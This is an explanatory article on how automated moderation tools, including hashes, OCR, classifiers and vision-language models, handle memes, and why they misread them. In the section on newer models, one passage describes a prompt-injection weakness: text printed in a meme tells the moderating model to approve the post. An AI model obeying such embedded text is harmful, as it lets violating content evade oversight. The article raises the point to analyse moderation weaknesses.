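# Why image classifiers misjudge memes, and whether people are needed to moderate them

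## What is a meme made of, and what does an image classifier see in it?

An internet meme is an image, usually with words on it, that people copy, alter and share, and that viewers understand partly through the versions they have seen before. Most memes are jokes, and some attack people. Social media companies use automated tools to find memes that break their rules. One such tool is the image classifier, a model that gives an image a score for each of several categories, such as "hateful" and "not hateful". Classifiers miss some hateful memes, and they wrongly flag some satire, in-jokes and posts that show hateful material in order to condemn it. Many of these errors occur because little of a meme's meaning is in the image file.

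The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in 1976, in *The Selfish Gene*, for a small unit of culture that passes from person to person by imitation. He shortened the Greek *mimema*, something imitated, to rhyme with "gene", and his examples included melodies, catchphrases and the idea of God. Shifman (2013), in *Memes in a Digital World*, adapted the idea to the internet. She treats an internet meme as a whole group of items whose makers knew of each other's versions and copied some of their content, form or stance. Content is the idea an item conveys, form is what people see and hear, and stance is the position the speaker takes towards the message, such as sincere or mocking.

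Copies of a meme can keep its form while changing its words and meaning. Shifman looked at 20 popular imitations of a 2007 video in which a tearful fan, Chris Crocker, begged the public to leave the singer Britney Spears alone. Almost all of them kept the form (one person, a white cloth, a single shot), but only two repeated Crocker's words, and the pleading had turned into irony. The sample is small and was picked by view count. Still, the pattern is a problem for moderation, because a machine can most easily match the form, which stays much the same even when the poster means something different.

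The most common visual form is the image macro, which *MemeSequencer* (2018) describes as an instantly recognisable template with text laid over it to suit a particular community. A template is a reusable picture or layout with its own conventional meaning. Other memes are edited images. After a 2011 photograph showed a campus policeman pepper-spraying seated student protesters, people pasted him into hundreds of other scenes. Shifman notes that an edit in which he sprayed the US Constitution condemned the police, while one in which he sprayed Rebecca Black, a widely mocked teenage singer, almost reversed the criticism of him.

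Screenshots of posts and headlines are borderline memes. *‘Toxic’ memes* (Martinez Pandiani, Tjong Kim Sang and Ceolin, 2025), a survey of 158 studies, describes research that trains networks to tell memes apart from screenshots, advertisements and film posters. But once people caption and alter a screenshot, it works like any other template, and a moderation tool has to deal with it whether or not it counts as a meme.

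### Six layers and a burning room

In January 2013 the cartoonist KC Green published a webcomic strip about a dog that stays calm in a burning house while it slowly melts. That April, according to Know Your Meme's *This Is Fine*, an entry in an online catalogue of memes, someone posted the first two panels to the forum 4chan. In them the dog sits smiling at a table with a mug, surrounded by flames, and remarks, "This is fine." The meme is harmless, and it takes a surprising amount of information to understand:

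1. The depicted objects, here a cartoon dog, a table, a mug and fire.
2. The printed words, "This is fine."
3. The combination. The fire is an emergency and the sentence is a reassurance, and neither is ironic until someone puts them together.
4. The template's convention. After years of reuse the panels stand for denial or resignation in a hopeless situation, and a viewer who knows this needs no explanation.
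5. Outside references. If the caption mentions finals week, the viewer has to know what finals are and why students dread them.
6. The setting of the post, meaning the account, the audience, the date and whatever the post is replying to.

Not every meme needs every layer. Hwang and Shwartz (2023) sorted 28 memes by hand from *MemeCap*, a collection of captioned Reddit memes, and found that 44% needed both picture and text for their metaphor to make sense. In others, the text or the picture was enough alone, or there was no metaphor. At the other extreme, *Large Vision-Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Data Annotation of Memes* (2025) describes a meme that uses a picture of coloured trash cans to complain about video game teammates who play badly in fancy costumes. A viewer couldn't work out that complaint from the picture alone.

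*M-QUEST* (De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski, 2026) instead uses ten dimensions, some of which subdivide the layers above. For example, "analogical mapping", the "X is Y" link between a label and the thing it sits on, belongs to the combination. *M-QUEST* also lists toxicity, which is a judgement about the meme rather than an ingredient of it. The scheme includes the community that a meme addresses or attacks, but not the account or the date. The model that extracts the information for the paper's test receives only the image file and what it has already extracted from it.

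That omission matters because the dog stands for different people in different posts. In *A decade on, the ‘This is fine’ creator*, an interview by Bowman (2023), Green recalled early captions about the start of finals week and about smiling at work while everyone is yelling. In those posts, the dog is the poster, who is making fun of himself. When the Republican Party's official Twitter account posted the meme during the opening of the Democratic convention in July 2016, the dog was the Democratic Party and the joke was an accusation. Reghay, in *Republicans used this meme to burn the DNC*, soon asked whether the picture didn't describe the Republicans. Green's own meaning was different again, since he drew the strip while trying to get his antidepressants right, but he told Bowman that he "made it vague on purpose."

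The Republicans and Reghay read the same picture and printed words as aimed at opposite targets. The stakes can be higher than a party quarrel. If the caption is the name of a town where a wildfire is burning, the meme is gallows humour when a resident posts it, but cruelty when it comes from an account that has spent the week jeering at residents.

### From pixels to a decision

A computer stores the dog as a grid of coloured dots, or pixels, each made up of three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Image classifiers commonly shrink a picture first, for example to 224 by 224 pixels, which comes to 150,528 numbers. The classifier then puts these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Roughly, the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to textures, shapes and whole objects such as flames or a face. The result is a list of perhaps several hundred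 numbers, called features, which summarise the image.

An image classifier learns from examples rather than handwritten rules. Engineers collect images that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights until its scores come close to the labels. The model therefore learns whatever pixel patterns correlate with the labels, whether or not those patterns are what made a meme hateful.

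The step from features to a score is short. The model multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a learned weight $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum $z$ into the range from 0 to 1:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If $z$ is 1.5, the score is 0.82. This can be read as an 82% chance that the meme is hateful only if someone has checked that about 82 in every 100 memes with this score are hateful.

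Acting on a classifier's score requires a threshold. When Hwang and Shwartz assembled their collection, they excluded every image that a nudity classifier scored above 0.9. A platform could delete posts above one threshold and send those above a lower one to a person. Where to set a threshold is a human judgment about which mistakes are worse, and changing the threshold doesn't change the scores.

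A classifier that receives only the image must therefore give the same score to the Republicans' post of the dog and a student's post of the same file, because the account, the date and the surrounding text aren't part of its input. With enough labelled examples, it could learn what a familiar template or slogan tends to mean. But it can't learn from the image who posted the file, however much it is trained, so it would need that information as a separate input.

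A vision-language model, which accepts images and text together and answers in text, can take that input. *Beyond the Literal* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), a text embedder does the same for the words, and a shared decoder uses both sequences to generate the answer piece by piece. The categories don't have to be fixed in training, so an operator can paste in the written rule, the post's title and the surrounding thread, and ask for a decision with reasons.

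The model may not make good use of all this. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a cheerful cartoon dog with the caption "another great Monday". People see at once that the poster is complaining about work, but models routinely describe the dog. Zhao and colleagues argue that this happens because encoders learn to represent what a picture shows, which makes the literal content easiest for the decoder to use. They trained models with a penalty for answers that restate the picture. On Reddit memes, one small open model's score for stating the poster's intent rose from 16.0 to 32.8 out of 100, measured by overlap with the wording of a reference answer. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger Google model, scored 44.9 without special training.

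The result only partly supports their explanation. Ordinary training on examples of intent accounted for 8.2 of those 16.8 points, and the final step, which added the penalty, accounted for 3.3. Lack of training on the task seems to matter at least as much as the tendency toward literal readings.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a classifier goes through 100 memes, of which 10 break a rule, and flags 12.

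| | Breaks the rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The 6 harmless memes it flagged are false positives, and the 4 violating ones it missed are false negatives. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, (6 + 84) / 100, or 90%. That is no better than a program that calls every meme harmless, which would also get 90%.

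Precision is the share of flagged memes that break the rule, here 6 / 12, or 50%. Recall is the share of violating memes that the classifier flags, here 6 / 10, or 60%. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. If the classifier then flagged 25 memes and 8 of them broke the rule, recall would rise to 80% and precision would fall to 32%.

The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. Here F1 is 0.55 for the violating memes and 0.94 for the harmless ones, so macro-F1 is 0.74. The program that calls everything harmless gets 0 and 0.95, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. This is why *MemeReaCon* (2025), a test of memes together with the Reddit posts they came from, reports macro-F1 as well as accuracy.

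AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a classifier ranks violating memes above harmless ones. It is the share of all pairs of one violating and one harmless meme, 900 pairs in this case, in which the violating one has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC ignores the threshold, a good value doesn't guarantee good decisions at the threshold a platform has picked. The table records only which side of the threshold each meme fell on, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.97.

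Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose the same classifier, with the same error rates, runs on a platform where 1 meme in 1,000 breaks the rule. Out of 100,000 memes, it would catch 60 of the 100 violating ones and flag 6,660 harmless ones. Precision would drop from 50% to under 1%, while recall and ranking quality would stay the same.

### Three tasks behind one label

Giving a meme a label such as "hateful" involves three tasks. The first is recognition, which is identifying what the image shows and what its words are. The second is interpretation, which is working out what the person who posted it means. The third is applying the rule, which is deciding whether a post with that meaning breaks it.

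One meme from Hwang and Shwartz's collection illustrates the gap between recognition and interpretation. The image shows Tom, the cartoon cat, smiling and shaking hands with two small cats. The poster means that they are grateful to their only two followers, one of which is their own second account. The detail about the second account comes from the post's title, "one of them is my alt".

*MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models on 1,253 Chinese and English memes. The researchers wrote an explanation of each meme and used checklists to score what the models' explanations covered. Every model did better on visible content than on the background knowledge the meme required, and the difference was 22.6 percentage points even for the strongest model. One model correctly described an ancient Chinese official holding an Oscar statuette, but it did not recognize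 the scene as the strategist Zhuge Liang mourning Zhou Yu, and it mistook a joke about performed grief for one about political scheming.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a complete explanation for 60.3% of the memes, and all but three of the 26 models scored below 40%. The scores are low partly because the test was demanding. An explanation had to meet about 12 requirements on average to count as complete, and the memes lean towards anime, comics and games because those depend heavily on insider knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the two graders, which could have biased the results, but the other grader ranked the models in nearly the same order.

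None of those checklists covers whether a meme breaks a rule, and interpreting a meme correctly isn't enough to decide that. Rules also don't match harm exactly. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues point out that platforms restrict nudity, although it isn't inherently harmful. In the wildfire case, two moderators could agree that the post mocks people who are losing their homes and still disagree about whether they must remove it. They would need to know whether the platform forbids mocking disaster victims or only attacks on people for things like religion or ethnicity.

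Research on memes doesn't always keep these tasks apart. *What Media Frames Reveal About Stance* (2025) summarises a scheme by Nguyen and Ng that sorts the field by whether a model has to produce a label, an interpretation of the meme or a justification for the label. Under that scheme, deciding whether a meme is hateful, as entrants to the Hateful Memes Challenge of 2020 had to do, is classification. But a wrong label doesn't show which task the model got wrong. A model that flags the dog in the burning room may have mistaken the cartoon flames for real violence, or it may have interpreted the joke correctly and applied the rule too broadly. Better image recognition would help only with the first mistake.

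## How do platforms' image tools process a meme?

Large platforms run several tools on an uploaded image, and most only do recognition. Some can determine what happens to a meme without interpreting it.

In an invented example, a photograph shows families waiting at a border fence, with the words "SEND THEM ALL BACK" in white capitals on a black strip along the bottom. The platform forbids calls to exclude people because they are migrants, so last month a moderator removed the meme and stored a fingerprint of it. Today someone uploads the same meme with "BACK" changed to "HELP".

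Four kinds of tool might process the new version: hash matching, OCR (optical character recognition, which turns printed words into text), trained classifiers, and a language model that receives the written policy. It makes sense to start with the tools that need the least computing power, although a platform can run several at once.

### Matching against known images

Hash matching compares an upload with images that someone has already judged. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel would be slow, so the software reduces each one to a short string of digits, called a hash. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel changes the whole string, so a user could escape detection by saving the file in another format. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the pictures look similar.

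Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper from the UK's communications regulator, describes a simple hashing method. The software turns the picture grey, divides it into a 5-by-5 grid and averages the brightness within each square. It then writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than the average of all the squares, which produces a 25-digit hash.

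Suppose the border meme's average brightness is 120, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the last word of its caption covers two squares with brightness 81 and 76. Changing that word from BACK to HELP slightly changes the amount of white in each square, so the values become, say, 75 and 78. The total brightness falls by 4, so the average across the 25 squares falls by 4/25, to 119.84. Both squares are still darker than average. The other 23 squares haven't changed, so one could go from darker than average to brighter only if its brightness were between 119.84 and 120. The two memes therefore almost certainly have the same hash, even though one is a demand to expel people and the other is an appeal to help them.

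Real perceptual hashes, such as PhotoDNA, are more elaborate. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. *Do You See What I See?*, a 2021 report by Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, outlines how it works. PhotoDNA converts the picture to grey, shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels, applies a filter, divides it into parts and takes measurements from them. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those of known images. The finer details are secret because people could use them to evade the system.

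Facebook (now Meta), by contrast, published the code for its own hash, PDQ, in August 2019. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, wrote that smaller companies and non-profits could use it to find copies of abusive images and share hashes with each other. PDQ treats a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to narrower stripes. It measures the strength of 256 fairly coarse patterns and records a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for the rest. Letters are mostly fine detail, so their exact shapes have little effect on the hash.

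The distance between two PDQ hashes $h$ and $h'$ is the number of positions at which they differ:

$$d(h,h') = \sum_{i=1}^{256} |h_i - h'_i|$$

PDQ's developers recommend counting a distance of 30 or less as a match, while two unrelated images should differ in about 128 positions. If the bits were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 8, so a distance of 30 would be about 12 standard deviations below the mean. But real images aren't random, and some hashes do produce accidental matches. Ofcom reproduces two unrelated, unedited pictures that have the same hash under Apple's NeuralHash.

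*PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) measures how far added text moves a PDQ hash, using 225,887 images from ten Australian police investigations into child exploitation. Adding one short word in the top left corner produced a hash whose distance from the original was below 20 for the vast majority of images and below 10 for most. These were case photographs rather than memes, but swapping BACK for HELP on the same strip changes a picture less than adding a word does, so the appeal for help would very probably match the meme that the moderator removed.

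Bigger changes can break the match. Dalins and colleagues also pasted an opaque police logo into the corner of each image, a quarter as wide as the image's shorter side, and just over half of the images were then more than 30 bits away from the original. Cropping was worse, as trimming even less than 5% of the picture was enough to break the match. People crop, screenshot and re-caption memes all the time, so this kind of matching can miss a hateful copy and also catch a harmless variant.

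Some newer matching systems solve part of this problem. Meta says SimSearchNet++ copes better with crops, blurs and screenshots, and uses OCR to verify matches between images that contain text. Such a check could detect that one border meme has BACK where the other has HELP. But Meta describes the system as a way to find copies of images that fact-checkers have already judged to be misinformation. PDQ on its own does not compare words.

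### Reading the caption

Facebook's 2018 system Rosetta is a well-documented early example of OCR on a large platform. It uses one model to find words in an image and another to transcribe them (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2018).

For the border meme, a quick filter would first estimate whether the image contains text. The system would then resize the image to 800 pixels on its longer side, and the first model would draw a box around each of the four words. The software would cut out the boxes, scale each to a height of 32 pixels and pass them to the second model. This model predicts a character, or a blank, at each position from left to right. The software then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so "A-LL-L" becomes "ALL" (the second blank preserves the double L). The output is a list of words and their positions.

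Facebook's Rosetta system extracted text from more than a billion public images and video frames a day, according to the company's engineering post *Rosetta* (2018). A single model covered several languages, including Arabic and Hindi. For Arabic, it predicted the characters from left to right, as it would for English, and the software then reversed them. Labelling images by hand in every language would have taken too long, so the engineers also trained the models on pictures with computer-generated text. They tuned this text to look like the captions on memes, which made the models somewhat less accurate on things like shop signs.

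Facebook's own list of remaining difficulties included rotated, warped or deliberately obscured words, and the risk that one model for many languages would be mediocre in each of them. Small errors can matter a lot in a short caption. If the software misread the last letter of the new border meme, it would produce "SEND THEM ALL HELL".

A perfect transcript can also lose information. In many memes, the words are labels on people or objects, and the joke depends on what each label is attached to. Rosetta stored the position of each word, but a classifier that receives only the words in sequence can't use those positions.

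Later systems combined OCR output with other information. Facebook's whole-post models began using text from images as one of their inputs, and SimSearchNet++ uses OCR to verify matches. Vision-language models can often read a caption directly from the image, which makes a separate OCR step optional. They can misread words too, and without a separate OCR step there may be no transcript to check.

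### Scoring the post

Unlike hash matching, a trained classifier can assess an image that nobody has judged before. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes building these classifiers in two stages. One group of engineers builds general models for tasks such as recognising what is in a photo or processing text. Another group uses these to build narrower models that predict whether a post breaks a particular rule, such as the one on hate speech.

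For years, most of these narrower models analyzed only part of a post. According to Facebook's *Community Standards report*, one classifier would check a photo for nudity and another for violence, while a separate set checked the text. This approach could easily fail on the original border meme. The photo contains no nudity or violence, and "SEND THEM ALL BACK" could be a complaint about a delivery of faulty shoes, so each classifier could correctly give its own part a low score.

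Facebook built a system called Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE), which represents the different parts of a post together so that a single prediction can draw on all of them. Meta explained that a picture and text can each be benign alone but offensive together. Shenkman and colleagues describe a use of WPIE against drug sales, in which a post offers a "full batch" of "special treats" beside a photo of baked goods and the system has to distinguish Rice Krispies squares from cannabis edibles. Meta's *How AI is learning to see the bigger picture* presents a later system that also covered comments in several languages and how people interacted with a post over time.

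But a classifier that receives the whole post still learns from past decisions. If moderators have removed many copies of the original border meme, that photograph and the words "SEND THEM ALL" will mostly be labeled "violating" in the training data. The new version has the same photograph and three of the four words. Unless the training data also includes harmless versions, the classifier may learn to flag anything that looks like the original. It also can't reflect a change in the rules until engineers retrain it or adjust its threshold.

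### Applying a written policy

A vision-language model can apply a written policy directly to a meme. The operator gives it the image, any text the user posted with it, the policy with its definitions and exceptions, and instructions on how to answer. The model might reply with a verdict, the clause that applies and a short reason. A language model that accepts only text first needs a transcript of the words in the image and a written description of the picture, and it can't recover anything the description leaves out.

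Suppose the rule for the border meme is that moderators remove calls to exclude people because they are migrants, but keep posts that repeat such a call in order to condemn it. To apply this rule, the model has to determine who "them" refers to, whether the caption is a call to exclude those people, and whether the user endorses it. The new version is allowed at the second step because sending help isn't exclusion. The old version is a call to exclude, so the decision depends on the third step. If a user posts it with the comment "Someone put this through my neighbour's door. Shame on them", the exception applies, but the model can detect this only if the operator includes the comment in the model's input.

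An operator who wants a score as well as a verdict can often get one from the model's probabilities for the next word. If the model must answer "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the post breaks the rule, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

With probabilities of 0.60 for "yes" and 0.20 for "no", the score is 0.75. This score, like a classifier's, needs checking against real posts before anyone treats it as a probability.

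The big advantage of this method is flexibility. If the platform adds an exception for satire, the operator edits a paragraph instead of collecting thousands of new examples. But the result depends on how well the model interprets the meme and the rule. A vague phrase in the policy, such as "dehumanising comparison", may lead to different verdicts from different models, or from the same model after a small rewording. Large models also cost more to run than hashes or small classifiers, which is a reason to use them only on posts that other tools have flagged.

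### From a score to an action

Platforms usually set several thresholds, each with its own action. The numbers here are invented, but the four outcomes are real ones:

| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | Remove the post automatically |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | Show the post to fewer people and send it to a reviewer |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | Send the post to a reviewer |
| Below 0.50 | Do nothing |

Showing a post to fewer people, known as demotion, limits the harm while the post waits for a decision. But it can also deprive a harmless joke of most of its audience before anyone has reviewed it.

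The threshold for removal depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a fraction $p$ of posts with a given score really do break the rule. Let $C_r$ be the harm of a wrong removal and $C_l$ the harm of leaving a violating post up. Removal then does less harm on average when

$$(1-p)\,C_r < p\,C_l, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_l}$$

If a wrong removal is 19 times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold should be 0.95. If the two are equally bad, it should be 0.5. I doubt anyone can put exact numbers on these harms, but you can see from the formula why a platform might want a much lower threshold for terrorist recruitment than for rude cartoons.

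Platforms can choose which posts in the queue for human review are seen first. In 2020, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*, Facebook gave more weight to posts that were spreading quickly, those related to serious harm such as suicide or terrorism, and those that resembled past violations. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it could mean a long wait for a wrongly demoted in-joke with a few dozen views.

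Hash matching uses the distance between two hashes, rather than a score of this kind, to decide whether images match. A match can trigger whatever action the platform chose for the original image. Meta noted that a single piece of misinformation may have thousands or millions of copies, and that matching lets fact-checkers spend their time on new claims rather than on copies.

Matching also repeats a reviewer's mistake on every copy of a meme. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 5% of harmless memes, and one harmless meme has 100,000 copies. If reviewers judged every copy separately and made their errors independently, they would remove about 5,000 copies. With matching, there is a 95% chance that no copies are removed and a 5% chance that all 100,000 are. The average is the same, but a mistake now removes the meme from the whole platform, as happened on Facebook with copies of a cartoon about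 the Colombian police. Such a mistake is easier to stop than thousands of separate errors, because deleting the faulty entry ends all further removals at once.

A bad entry in a hash database can also spread between companies. Davis and Rosen explain that Facebook shares hashes of terrorist propaganda through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, so that other companies can remove the same material. Shenkman and colleagues object that each member nominates images by its own standards and that outsiders can't audit the database. Ofcom adds that if nobody keeps the original images, it may be impossible to find out why a hash is in a database or whether a match is correct.

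### The critics' list, and what newer models change

When the COVID-19 pandemic sent moderators home in 2020, platforms relied more on automation. Shenkman and colleagues cite reporting by Politico that takedowns rose dramatically while the tools correctly detected far less of the questionable content. Their report groups the weaknesses of automated tools under five headings:

- Robustness: small changes can defeat a tool. In one experiment, researchers altered a photo of skiers so that a Google system labelled it a dog.
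- Data quality: tools inherit the biases and gaps in their training data. There are far more images of nudity to learn from than images of real shootings.
- Context: tools can detect nudity much more easily than they can tell art from abuse. A hash match can't distinguish a journalist's use of an extremist image from an extremist's.
- Measurability: accuracy figures mean little when violations are rare, and nobody can count the violations that every tool missed.
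- Explainability: a large neural network does not produce a plain account of how it reached a result.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in 2020 that automated moderation should be highly transparent. York and McSherry returned to that argument in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026). They conclude that platforms should seldom use automated moderation without human review, and that the law should never require automated filtering.

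The CDT report came out before platforms could use today's vision-language models, which have weakened some of its objections. The biggest change is that a model given the picture, the caption, the user's comment and the policy together can separate the two border memes and recognise when someone is sharing the hateful one to condemn it. Meta claims in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its newer systems understand more slang and niche subcultures, but it lists no results for memes. Even the best model in Wang and colleagues' test often missed part of a meme's meaning.

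Gaps in training data matter less than they did, because a model can apply a written rule to types of violation for which the platform has few labelled examples. The model must still recognise what a meme refers to, and it is probably better at recognising American film stills than a joke that circulates in one Kenyan town. The policy can't make up for this unless someone adds the missing background to it.

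Explanations have improved less. A user who appeals a classifier's verdict gets only a number, whereas a vision-language model can generate a reason, such as that "them" refers to the families in the photo, which the user can dispute. But the model generates its explanation the same way as any other text, so the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. An auditor would learn more by changing one part of the meme at a time, such as the last word of the caption, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

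A different font or a slight crop might make an older tool misjudge a meme, but should matter less to a model that can read the caption and describe the scene. However, a model that follows written instructions has a weakness that a hash doesn't, because someone can print text in the image telling the model to approve the post, and the model may treat it as part of its task.

To estimate how many violating memes it misses, a platform still has to take a random sample of posts, including those that no tool flagged, and have them judged by a method it trusts more than the tool. If a second model judges them, the platform learns only how often the two models disagree and can't detect the mistakes they share.

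The order of the tools also limits how much a better model can help. If the platform automatically removes every hash match, it deletes the appeal to help the families at the fence before the vision-language model receives it.

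## Why is it hard to combine the picture with the words?

The original border meme could get past separate classifiers for photos and text because its meaning depends on both together. Most research on this problem uses a collection of 10,000 memes that Facebook's AI researchers released in May 2020, along with a competition called the Hateful Memes Challenge. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a meme that is mean rather than hateful. "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment and a photo of a skunk is harmless, but putting the sentence on the photo makes it an insult.

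### Rebuilding the memes

Kiela and colleagues began with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators from an outside company then dropped memes that weren't in English or that broke other rules, such as those against nudity and calls to violence. They also dropped memes with slurs, since a text classifier can catch a slur without the picture. About 46,000 remained.

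Annotators rebuilt these memes before adding them to the collection. For each one, they looked for a Getty Images stock photo that would preserve the meaning, and put the original words on it. If the original showed a desert, for example, they picked a similar desert, according to Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020). If no photo would do, they discarded the meme. Rebuilding gave Facebook images it had the right to share and an exact transcript of every caption, so OCR mistakes couldn't affect the results.

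Different annotators, with four hours of training, then rated each rebuilt meme as hateful, not hateful or uncertain. They defined hate speech, much as Facebook's own rule did, as an attack on people because of characteristics such as race, religion, sex, disability or immigration status. This included comparing people to animals and mocking hate crimes, but not insulting a celebrity for reasons unrelated to these characteristics or attacking a terrorist group. Experts settled the cases where the annotators strongly disagreed.

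The last step was to make benign confounders, which are harmless memes that differ from a hateful one only in the picture or only in the words. For the skunk meme, one confounder puts the same sentence on a photo of roses. Another keeps the skunk but changes the words to "Skunks have a very particular smell." Confounders make it harder for a classifier to score well through shortcuts, such as flagging every meme that contains the word "white", because the same words or picture appear in both hateful and harmless memes. The whole process took annotators an average of 27 minutes for each meme in the final collection.

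The main test set has 1,000 memes, half of them hateful:

| Type of meme | Number |
|---|---|
| Hateful only through the combination | 400 |
| Hateful through the picture or the words alone | 100 |
| Harmless, made by replacing the picture | 200 |
| Harmless, made by replacing the words | 200 |
| Other harmless memes | 100 |

Guessing gets 50% of these right. A new group of trained annotators, who weren't experts, got 84.7%. A classifier that received only the picture managed 52.7%, and one that received only the words managed 62.8%. Averaging the scores of a picture classifier and a text classifier gave 63.2%, which is hardly an improvement. The best of the models that Kiela and colleagues tried, Visual BERT, reached 69.5%. (DrivenData's *Hateful Memes*, the competition organiser's results page, puts the best baseline at under 65%, but the paper's own table has the higher figure.)

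### Why adding two scores isn't enough

The simplest way to combine a picture $v$ with a text $t$ is to give each its own score, add the two, and flag the meme if the total is above a threshold:

$$\text{score}(v,t) = a(v) + b(t)$$

Averaging the two scores ranks memes in the same order as adding them, because halving every total doesn't change their order. A classifier that puts the picture's features and the text's features in one long list and takes a weighted sum is also adding two scores, because the sum splits into a part that depends only on the picture and a part that depends only on the words.

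This formula can correctly classify one hateful meme and its two confounders. Suppose the skunk gets 1 point and the roses 0, while "Love the way you smell today" gets 1 point and "Skunks have a very particular smell" 0. The hateful meme then scores 2 and each confounder scores 1, so a threshold of 1.5 gets all three right. Kiela and colleagues write that a system has to be multimodal to solve their test. For these three memes, a system does need both the picture and the words, but it only needs to add their scores.

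The formula breaks down when two memes should be flagged and both become harmless if they swap captions. Suppose a second meme shows a Muslim family dressed up for Eid, with the words "Pests in my garden again". It compares people to animals, so it is hateful. If the captions trade places, the skunk meme becomes an ordinary complaint about a skunk, and the family meme becomes a compliment. With some arbitrary scores for the four parts, the totals are:

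| | "Love the way you smell today" (0.3) | "Pests in my garden again" (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk (0.5) | 0.8, should be flagged | 1.3, harmless |
| Family (0.1) | 0.4, harmless | 0.9, should be flagged |

To catch both attacks, the threshold has to be below 0.8, but then the classifier also flags the complaint about the skunk. Other scores wouldn't help. Call the pictures $v_1$ and $v_2$, their original captions $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the threshold $\theta$. If the classifier flags both attacks, their totals must add up to more than $2\theta$:

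$$a(v_1)+b(t_1)+a(v_2)+b(t_2) > 2\theta$$

If it passes both harmless memes, their totals can add up to at most $2\theta$:

$$a(v_1)+b(t_2)+a(v_2)+b(t_1) \le 2\theta$$

The left-hand sides contain the same four numbers, so the two statements can't both be true. In the table, each diagonal adds up to 1.7. An additive classifier must get at least one of the four memes wrong, whatever scores it uses.

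Multiplying the two scores instead doesn't solve the problem if they are positive, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the same argument applies. A model can solve it by giving each picture and each caption several features, multiplying the matching features, and adding the results. Suppose the first feature is 1 if a picture shows something smelly, or if a caption is about how "you" smell. The second is 1 if a picture shows people, or if a caption calls its subject a pest. The skunk and its original caption are then both (1, 0), and the family and its original caption are both (0, 1). The total is 1 for both attacks and 0 for both harmless memes. The skunk picture now raises the score only when the caption is about smell.

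Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, tested this difference on artificial data. Each "picture" and each "text" was a list of random numbers, and the correct label depended on the result of this kind of multiplication. An additive model got 52.8% right, about what guessing would get, while a small neural network got 99.0%.

But a model that can combine the two inputs doesn't necessarily do so. To find out, Hessel and Lee run a trained model on every picture with every caption, including pairs that never occurred together. They take the average score for each picture, $\bar f(v)$, the average for each caption, $\bar f(t)$, and the average over all pairs, $\bar f$. They then replace the model's scores with the best additive imitation of them:

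$$\hat f(v,t) = \bar f(v) + \bar f(t) - \bar f$$

A perfect model would score the two attacks above at 1 and the two harmless memes at 0. Every average would then be 0.5, so the imitation would give all four memes the same score, 0.5. Hessel and Lee also tried the method on seven tasks with real posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, such as predicting a post's sentiment or popularity, and the imitation often did about as well as the original model. The models could combine pictures with words, but most of what they had learned was additive.

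The swap problem can't be the main reason why the 2020 baselines did badly. An ideal classifier that received only the words could get 80% on the test set. It would flag every caption that belongs to a hateful meme and pass all the others, so its only mistakes would be the 200 memes with a replaced picture. The real text classifier got 62.8%, because it is hard to tell from an innocent sentence that someone has paired it with a nasty picture. Much of the difficulty was in getting useful features from the picture and the words before combining them.

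### Letting the picture change the words

Visual BERT uses joint attention. It turns the words of the caption and regions of the picture into one sequence of vectors, and then updates each vector using all the others. From each vector the model calculates a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $u$, which are three shorter lists of $d$ numbers. The weight that item $i$ gives to item $j$, and the new vector for item $i$, are

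$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad x_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,u_j$$

The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies features of a word by features of a picture region, a step that an additive model lacks. If "smell" gives a large weight to the skunk, the new vector for "smell" contains information about the skunk, and later layers can respond to the two together. The vector would be different if the picture showed roses instead.

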